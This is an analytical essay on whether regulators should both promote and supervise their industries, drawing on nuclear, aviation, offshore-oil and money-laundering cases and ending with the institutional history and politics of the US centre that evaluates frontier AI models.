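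Britain's plan for supervising lawyers' and accountants' compliance with money-laundering rules comes closer to separating promotion from supervision. Twenty-two professional bodies check whether their members follow the rules, and several also represent those members' interests. The bodies' income comes largely from the people they supervise. In October 2025 the Treasury announced that it would give this work to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already supervised financial firms and oversaw the professional bodies' performance.

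The Treasury argued mainly that the quality of supervision was uneven and that having so many supervisors made the system complex, so removing a conflict of interest was only part of the reason. The plan would also replace many supervisors with one, move the work into a public authority and transfer some firms from the tax authority. If supervision improves, it will be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible. The FCA would presumably also know less at first about the members' work than the professional bodies do.

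The transfer still needed legislation when the Treasury announced the decision, so there were no results to study. The FCA, which would take over the work, also has a promotional duty. Since 2023 it has had an objective to support the international competitiveness and growth of the British economy, secondary to its main objectives of protecting consumers, markets and competition.

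## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Banks report their bad loans regularly, so researchers can often see within a few years whether a new supervisor has made a difference. Reactors, airliners and drilling rigs rarely fail badly, so most of what we know about their supervisors comes from inquiries that followed a disaster. Investigators can examine an agency in detail, but their findings are biased because they study only agencies that had a disaster. If ten agencies both promoted and supervised an industry and one of them had a disaster, investigators would list its two duties among the causes without examining the other nine.

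### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging them to build reactors and licensing those reactors. These responsibilities soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit, and the AEC's own safety advisers reported that they didn't know enough to be confident it could run safely at that site. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

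In 1961 the AEC tried to separate the two jobs internally by giving the licensing staff their own director, who reported straight to the commissioners and no longer to the manager in charge of developing reactors. But the commissioners still made the final decisions on both jobs, and the development side still controlled most of the research on reactor safety. It preferred to spend money on new types of reactor, while the licensing staff wanted research on the ordinary ones that utilities were already ordering. When the AEC held hearings in 1972 on whether emergency cooling systems would work, some of its own experts testified that they had doubts.

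Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, a book on American regulators with several duties, describes years of mounting complaints that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had rules too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit its harm. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, giving licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split also suited supporters of energy development, because after the 1973 oil embargo Congress wanted a single agency to fund research on every kind of energy.

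The NRC opened in January 1975 with much of the AEC's licensing staff and most of its rules. Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that some of the old promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This finding is especially useful because Congress had removed the promotional duty before the accident. Many of the officials had stayed on from the AEC and kept their old habits.

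The NRC became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and critics have since accused it of being too cautious. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Excessive caution by a supervisor with no stake in the industry's growth could explain this, but utilities had already begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. We can't tell from this history how many reactors a more balanced regulator would have licensed.

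### Fukushima and Japan's new regulator

At the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was still part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials routinely moved between the two. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office reviewed NISA's work but could only advise.

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, yet it gave the company no specific instructions.

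Either a promotional ministry or regulatory capture would explain such a failure well, and the inquiry found both. NISA lacked independence from the ministry and relied on the utilities for expertise. The inquiry also found that the advisory commission had been no tougher. When the commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, it asked the utilities to write the justification for not doing so. The commission was outside the industry ministry at the time, so removing NISA from the ministry might not have been enough.

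By mid-August 2011, as Carrigan describes, the government had announced a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. Opposition parties thought this plan left ministers with too much influence, and in June 2012 the Diet instead created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA belongs to the Environment Ministry administratively, but its five commissioners have fixed terms and make their own decisions. The law also restricts NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, which addresses the career incentives that had made NISA's officials reluctant to upset their colleagues.

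The NRA wrote stricter standards and applied them to old reactors as well as new ones. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. NISA seems unlikely to have done that. But courts and local governors also kept reactors closed. And the Diet had changed the regulator's ministry, political independence and rules at the same time, after an accident that frightened the country, and any of these could have made the regulator stricter.

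A 2023 law moved some of the authority back to the industry ministry, which now decides whether a reactor may run beyond 40 years. The NRA used to make that decision, and it still checks whether ageing reactors are safe. One of its five commissioners voted against the change to the rules.

### Putting growth back into nuclear regulation

American policy has moved in a similar direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a version that describes its work as enabling the safe use of nuclear technology.

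This change is weaker than a promotional mandate because it doesn't require the NRC to make the industry grow. It mostly requires the NRC to consider the harms of delay, which could correct an overcautious supervisor but make a balanced one too lenient. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on how cautious the NRC was before, which its supporters and critics dispute.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on the NRC goes further. It makes facilitating nuclear power part of the commission's mission and tells it to consider the economic and national-security benefits of more nuclear energy alongside safety. The NRC must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider the model behind its radiation limits, which assumes that even very small doses do some harm. The order also calls for a complete revision of the commission's regulations by November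 2026 and for staff cuts. Its stated goal is to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

The NRC has lost political independence at the same time. A separate order of February 2025 put the rules of independent agencies under White House review, and in June 2025 the president dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. A commissioner who thinks a review needs more time now has to consider both the growth target and the risk of being dismissed. The effects of the target will be hard to separate from those of the lost independence.

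NRC reviews have become faster. The commission finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the originally scheduled 27. The NRC may have cut waste, or it may now ask fewer questions, and speed alone doesn't show which. Serious accidents are so rare that accident records won't show it for many years either. A better early sign would be whether the commission's staff still raise difficult objections and whether the commissioners accept them.

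### The Federal Aviation Administration without its promotional duty

In 1958, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the job of both promoting civil aviation and regulating its safety. Congress reconsidered this dual role after May 1996, when oxygen generators started a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner and it crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Years earlier, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, had recommended fire detection and suppression for such holds. The FAA had declined to require them because it thought the benefit did not justify the cost.

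In October 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety and security the agency's highest priorities. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they did not intend to change the FAA's structure or functions and wanted to address a possible public perception of conflict. The FAA still has a statutory duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The reform therefore came closer to ranking the agency's mandates than to separating them.

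American airlines then became much safer, and from February 2009 to April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. The new statutory wording probably had little to do with this, since airlines had better cockpit warning systems and a large joint programme with the FAA for finding hazards before they caused crashes. The FAA's attitude seems to have changed less than its statute. In 2003 it adopted a policy of treating the companies it regulated as customers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the agency and the airline.

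The biggest failure involved Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. A panel of international regulators and the Transportation Department's inspector general each found that the FAA had not fully understood the software when it certified the aircraft.

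The FAA relied on Boeing for much of the certification work. Federal law allows the agency to delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The House transportation committee also found, in the September 2020 final report of its inquiry, that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging.

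These findings concern a different problem from the one Congress addressed in 1996. Building more engineering expertise inside the FAA would have cost a lot of money, and deleting a promotional duty did not provide any. A separate safety agency with the same budget would also have had to depend on Boeing. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical of delegation than the House and found the system sound overall. The committee was right that the FAA could not check every part of an airliner itself, but someone at the agency still had to know which parts were new and dangerous.

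The FAA also accepted some of the risk knowingly. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA took this risk, which kept Boeing's most important product in service, more than 20 years after its duty to promote air commerce had ended.

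Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose changes to critical systems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to replace the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but it also found that the FAA's audits had been too weak to catch the company's repeated record-keeping problems. The new certification rules would not have prevented the blowout, because it resulted from a failure in manufacturing rather than design.

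### The offshore regulator and the Gulf oil spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the best-documented case, partly because the official inquiry and the leading academic study disagree about it. Companies that want to drill in American federal waters buy a lease on an area of seabed. They pay rent until the area produces oil and then royalties, a share of the oil's value. Until October 2010 the MMS sold the leases, collected the money and regulated drilling safety.

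The arrangement was meant to fix problems with an earlier separation. According to Carrigan's dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), two agencies in the Interior Department had previously shared the work. One handled lease sales, and the other, the US Geological Survey, supervised drilling and collected royalties. They argued over jurisdiction and let applications pile up. The Geological Survey was a scientific body with little interest in accounting, and an independent commission estimated that its failure to collect royalties properly cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. When Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982, the House Appropriations Committee approved, and Congress's auditors had already recommended that the department look into consolidating the work.

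On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was finishing a well for BP. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, roughly 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled in 1989, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. Within about a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into three agencies because its missions conflicted.

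President Obama's inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. But it also said that the MMS's mix of duties had confused its goals and made it more open to outside pressure. The law required "expeditious and orderly development" as well as safety, and nobody had told the agency how to balance them. Politicians wanted revenue from leases and companies wanted quick permits, so the agency tended to favor development. The commission's full report, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, described "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that had existed since the agency was created.

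Under several administrations, the MMS tried to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety across all their operations, including contractors' work. The industry objected, and the rule did not appear until September 2010, five months after the explosion. The agency also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but the White House budget office agreed with companies that this would cost too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were not reporting many injuries.

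### Why Carrigan doubts the official explanation

Carrigan found in his own ratings data that regulators with other duties generally do worse, but he doubts that this explains the MMS's poor performance. His argument about collecting revenue is considerably stronger than his argument about selling leases.

The agency's pursuit of revenue could have weakened safety only if inspectors had some reason to care about revenue, but Carrigan found that inspectors and revenue staff barely dealt with each other. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, compared with 5% and 69% of its engineers and investigators. The groups used different computer systems, and the offshore staff did not always pass on corrected production figures that the accountants needed to check royalties. This extensive internal separation made revenue collection harder.

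The two sides also competed for money. In years before Congress changed the funding rules, each extra dollar in the revenue budget was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore group. The estimate is based on 27 yearly figures, and budgets drift over time for many reasons, so I would not rely on the exact ratio. Still, the pattern makes it less plausible that the offshore group was a partner in maximising revenue.

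Critics had called the new funding rule a particularly bad incentive because it let the MMS fund part of its budget from offshore rents. Carrigan answers that companies paid this rent only on leases that were not yet producing, so an agency that wanted more of it should have refused permission to drill. Congress also set in advance how much rent the agency could keep, and collections exceeded that amount. These facts refute the claim that the rule rewarded lax inspections. Selling more leases would still have brought in more rent, but the cap left the agency little to gain. The offshore group's budget, which had been falling for years, grew by 34% after inflation between 1997 and 2009, and the group badly needed the staff.

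The second part concerns the offshore group itself, where the people who planned lease sales worked closely with those who regulated drilling. Carrigan concedes that a conflict could arise here, but he argues that politics explains why safety lost out rather than leasing. In the agency's first 13 years, 21 of the congressional hearings at which its staff appeared included significant discussion of offshore regulation, compared with one in the next 15 years. A 2006 law required the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf, most of them previously off limits, for lease within a year. From 1996 to 2009 the budget for regulation grew by 2.3% a year, while those for leasing and for evaluating oil resources grew by 3.7%.

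Presidents of both parties wanted more drilling, and the public increasingly did too. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills." Carrigan concludes that a regulator with only one duty would have faced the same pressure and probably behaved in much the same way. If it had resisted, politicians would have complained about a rogue agency.

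The history of the two failed rules partly supports Carrigan, because a separate safety agency would have faced the same companies and the same White House budget office. But its head would have had no lease sales to deliver and would have lost less by fighting for the rules in public. The polls are also weaker evidence than he suggests. They asked people to choose between the environment and economic growth or energy production, and somebody who prefers growth may still want inspectors to keep wells from exploding.

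Both accounts give politicians and the industry a large role, and they differ mainly on whether its structure made the agency easier to pressure. Carrigan gives fairly convincing evidence that revenue collection was not to blame. For leasing, he shows where the pressure came from, but not how much of it a separate agency would have withstood.

A third possible explanation is that the regulators were too friendly with the industry. The department's inspector general had found that staff in a Louisiana district office accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from companies. Many had worked on the same platforms and had known the companies' employees since childhood. But investigators for the presidential commission found no evidence that ethical lapses had helped cause the blowout, according to a passage quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog. The gifts had also mostly stopped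 by 2007. They are a sign of regulatory capture but explain little about why this well was badly designed.

### Splitting the offshore agency and putting it back together

The revenue office separated by October 2010 with little difficulty because it had never worked closely with the others. Dividing leasing from safety took a year longer. In its plan, the department described the work of those two groups as tightly interconnected and warned that they would have to keep coordinating after the split. Carrigan expected the split to bring back some of the problems that the MMS had been created to solve.

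The National Commission, by contrast, thought the plan was a significant improvement but still did too little to protect safety staff from pressure for production and revenue. It wanted an independent safety agency within the department, which Congress never created. The leasing and safety bureaus had different directors, but both reported to the same assistant secretary, and any later secretary could replace the order that separated the bureaus.

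The results were mixed. The department required stronger blowout preventers and finally made companies adopt safety management systems. Yet in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that restructuring at the safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In 2019, after a new administration made energy production a priority, the bureau relaxed parts of its main rule on controlling wells. Carrigan had predicted roughly this outcome for a regulator that had a single duty but remained under the same political control.

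In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum put the leasing and safety bureaus back together. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and computer systems as the main reasons. It also argues that a single bureau can deploy its experts better and will advance the administration's plans for energy and minerals. The safety rules adopted since 2010 stay in force. The new director must report on improvements to inspections within a year and set clear lines of authority for safety, so some internal separation may survive.

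Revenue collection stays separate, explicitly to avoid a conflict of interest. Carrigan's evidence suggests that this separates the wrong function, because he found little sign that revenue had affected safety, whereas leasing and safety could conflict. But his argument about coordination supports the merger. He thought that leasing and safety staff depended on each other's work and that separating them would seriously hinder it.

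The order justifies the merger partly by claiming that reviews of the disaster blamed companies and "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The presidential commission blamed the companies for the blowout but also concluded that the agency's combined duties had weakened it. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old system have warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight. Two days before Burgum signed the order, leading Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine whether the merger could undermine the reforms made after the spill (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

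The merger could be useful to researchers because no accident prompted it, whereas the previous split followed a disaster that would have made almost any regulator stricter. If inspectors start issuing fewer penalties or approving permits with fewer conditions, the aftermath of a spill can't explain the change. A shift in political priorities still could, since the administration behind the merger also wants more drilling.

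### Britain and Norway

Britain removed offshore safety from the Department of Energy's responsibilities after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 men. The department had been responsible for both oil production and offshore safety. A government committee had examined this arrangement in 1980, and most of its members were content to leave safety with the department. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha only weeks before the explosion, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use.

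Cullen's 1990 report recommended moving offshore safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive, which already supervised safety in factories and other workplaces and took over in April 1991. Cullen gave much weight to the Executive's wider expertise and its approach to regulation, so the case for the transfer did not rest only on conflicting duties. He also proposed that every operator submit a "safety case", a document showing in detail that it had identified the major dangers on an installation and could control them. Companies would have to think through their own risks rather than just comply with a list of rules.

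No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. It is hard to tell how much separation contributed, because Britain changed the supervisor and the method of supervision within a few years of each other, and companies had already begun fitting better emergency valves. The American commission wanted to copy both the independence and the safety case, but the safety case might account for most of the improvement.

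Norway is a more informative case because no disaster forced it to act. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate managed the country's oil resources from 1972 and later also supervised offshore safety. It reported to the petroleum ministry on resources and to another ministry on safety, so a conflict between the two duties could go to the cabinet instead of being settled by the petroleum minister alone. In 1980, while the directorate held both duties, a floating platform used as living quarters, the *Alexander L. Kielland*, capsized and killed 123 people. Norway kept the duties together and then went more than two decades without a comparable offshore disaster.

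In 2004, as part of a general reform of supervisory agencies, Norway's government moved safety regulation from the old directorate into a new Petroleum Safety Authority. It had experienced staff and no role in developing oilfields, but Norway's Auditor General concluded in 2019 that its supervision often had too little effect on companies and that it had been slow to use its stronger powers. The old directorate's quieter decades have received much less attention as evidence about combined agencies than the American failure has, but a fair comparison needs such cases.

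### Whether a country can afford to separate

Admirers of Norway have usually pointed to a different separation, between its national oil company, the ministry that sets policy and the technical regulator. Norway has kept the three apart since the 1970s, and development organisations have considered recommending this "Norwegian Model" to other oil producers. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries with widely different arrangements to examine how the model might work elsewhere.

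"Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'", a 2011 study of ten countries, concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating commercial, policy and regulatory functions. Separation had worked where institutions were capable and political competition was strong. In countries whose leaders faced no serious challenge, a single body often did the commercial and regulatory work adequately, though the arrangement might not survive a change of leader. States that lacked capacity could do better by keeping the functions together until they had built more. The hardest cases were countries with strong political competition but weak institutions, where no one could control the whole sector and the government struggled to set up separate bodies that worked.

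Capacity matters because a regulator must employ people who understand reservoirs and contracts well enough to question an oil company. If a country has only a few such people and most work for the national oil company, a new regulator will have legal powers but not enough knowledge to use them. Political competition presumably helps because a leader's rivals have reason to complain when the oil company ignores its regulator.

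Heller and Marcel's *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* compares three arrangements for regulating the industry: by an independent agency, by a ministry or by the national oil company. According to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, countries with little capacity have had more technical and economic success when they concentrated resources in the national oil company. The institute also warns against too much concentration and advises governments to move towards separate powers cautiously and in stages. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Norway's national oil company, says the country's success depended on much more than its administrative formula.

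The ten-country study is of limited use for questions of safety because it judged how well countries ran and developed their oil sectors, and a country could do well on that measure while its workers faced serious danger. Ten countries are also too few to separate the effects of capacity and politics from the other differences between, for example, a monarchy and a democracy. The point about expertise probably still applies to safety, since Norway had built up experienced inspectors over three decades and could transfer them when it created its safety authority in 2004.

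## The US centre that evaluates frontier models

The American testing centre has no supervisory powers, so a promotional bias could affect only which models it tests, what it reports and whom it tells. Such a bias would be harder to detect than one at the old offshore regulator, whose permits and inspection records investigators could read.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that works on measurement and voluntary standards. It did so in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements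 did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The institute and its British counterpart did, however, publish results from joint tests of both companies' models later that year.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to impose standards, so it is unclear which ones he meant. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial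 AI, with work on safety and vulnerabilities continuing.

By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks as the 2025 statement, mostly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The table sorts the tasks by purpose.

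| Task | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Promotion and evaluation |
| Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | Promotion and evaluation |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks | Evaluation |
| Assess American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Evaluation, partly for competitive purposes |
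| Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Evaluation |
| Develop test methods and run evaluations with other agencies | Evaluation |
| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international standards | Promotion |

Most of the listed tasks concern evaluation, and Lutnick's promise to "enhance" innovation is not among them. But the last task, discouraging foreign regulation of American companies, could conflict with the testing. If the centre published a dangerous weakness it had found in an American model, a foreign government could cite the finding as a reason to regulate those companies. Neither document ranks the tasks, so the head of the centre would have to decide which came first, or ask the Commerce Secretary.

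The centre's promotional work includes a programme, launched in February 2026, on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the programme's aims as encouraging industry-led standards and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The centre also planned to hold sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries. Some of this work helps safety, since the programme includes research on the security of agents. But the centre's small staff has to do it alongside testing models, and the companies they consult about adoption may include some whose models they test.

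### How the testing works

The centre gets access to American models by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover tests after release and allow the centre to work in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

After the tests, the centre reports to the developer and to other parts of government. It hopes the findings will lead to "voluntary product improvements", but nobody has to act on them. The count of 40 therefore shows that companies cooperate and that the centre is busy, but not how many serious flaws the centre found or how many of those the companies fixed.

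Outsiders have had little chance to find out. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American testers may have found fewer, or their findings may have stayed private or classified.

The centre's published assessments are often of Chinese models. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, they include reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two explanations fit this record. The centre has a duty to help American companies compete, so it may be publicising the weaknesses of rival models and discussing those of American models privately. But the same record could also arise without any favouritism. Z.ai and DeepSeek release these models openly, so the centre can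 download and test them without promising anything. An American company that supplies an unreleased model with its safeguards off will want confidentiality, and might not supply the model without it.

The centre has also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements it announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on those partnerships. The announcement did not explain which terms had changed, so it is unclear from it whether the changes help the testing, for example by making it easier for companies to hand over models, or weaken it by giving companies more control over the findings.

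Money limits all this work. Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a temporary loan. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives $10 million a year, which matches the amount that Transformer reports from Congress's regular appropriation. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives about $15 million for 2026. The loan also explains most of the difference between the two outlets' comparisons with the British institute, which has eight times as much money by AP's estimate and almost six times as much by Transformer's. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the centre can plan on, since the loan will run out.

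### A dismissed director and a deleted announcement

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

The risk of regulatory capture can be a good reason to keep a company's former employee from running the body that tests its models. An ordinary concern about conflicts of interest could have led the White House to keep Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. But the administration was already in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Some officials thought this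 feud was behind the dismissal, the Hindustan Times reports. The episode is therefore mainly evidence of political control. A wish to promote the industry explains it poorly, because the White House was removing someone with ties to a leading American developer.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. Under Fall, the centre announced its agreements with the three companies on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government's website. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026), and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately commented.

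A month later, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by the Hindustan Times) that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. If so, the officials may only have wanted to avoid announcing a testing policy twice. The testing itself seems to have continued after the deletion, and Transformer reported in July that it was going on as before. But the deletion showed that the centre could not decide for itself whether to tell the public which companies had agreed to testing.

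### Executive Order 14409

Until 2 June, the centre had been the main government body testing models before release, under agreements with individual companies. An order Trump signed that day created a second route, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the centre.

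Under the order, the government develops a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other security officials. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The two can also choose those partners together, so that companies running power grids or hospitals, for instance, can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar model.

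The order provides no new money, and it covers fewer dangers than the centre, which tests for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model if it was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

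The order gave the agencies running the new tests some of the same mixed instructions as those running the old ones. It sets a policy of promoting both innovation and security, and it opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gives the leading role to security agencies, which do not exist to help AI companies grow, and this looks like a step towards structural separation. But the Treasury, one of the three leading bodies, is also responsible for economic policy.

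The increase in secrecy was clearer. The scheme was due on 1 August and officials finished it that month, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The good reasons for keeping the tests secret apply much less to the rules for how companies and the government should work together.

### The halt to public reports

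A few days after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Cairncross had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluation. The halt was to last while the government implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models and share results inside the government.

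Security is a reasonable explanation for stopping the reports. An attacker could use a report on how well a model finds software flaws to choose which model to use, and the government had just decided to classify its own tests of such abilities. Rivalry between officials is another explanation. Some in the administration were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Her statement addressed the reported rivalry but did not explain why the reports had to stop.

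A wish to spare American companies bad publicity seems a less likely motive, since OpenAI was among those urging officials to preserve the centre's power. But the companies' reasons for supporting the centre are unclear. They may value its expertise, since it is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. Or they may prefer a friendly civilian evaluator to security officials who could slow a launch. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about such delays.

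The centre still published some work. The assessment of GLM-5.2 must have come after the halt, because Z.ai released the model only on 16 June. NIST has also issued guidance from the centre, under its newest name, on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing. AP's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. Reports on models seem to have become rare, and the only known exception concerns a Chinese model. A single case does not establish a policy, but it is consistent with officials allowing reports that help American companies or warn about foreign technology.

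Ted Budd, a Republican senator and one of the centre's defenders in Congress, made the same argument when he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the halt on 30 June. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones. Five days earlier, a House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Budd's reasoning shows how a promotional mandate can help an evaluator by giving politicians who want American companies to win a reason to defend its reports, though it helps less when a report would make an American company look bad.

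If the halt was meant to last only until the government implemented the order, officials could have lifted it after finishing the testing scheme in August. AP's November account, even allowing for its exaggeration, suggests they mostly did not.

### The block on Anthropic's models

The centre's limited influence was most obvious on 12 June, when its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The centre had apparently just tested one of them, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do.

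According to Transformer, though, the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor and former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access, and another White House official argued for terms more favourable to industry.

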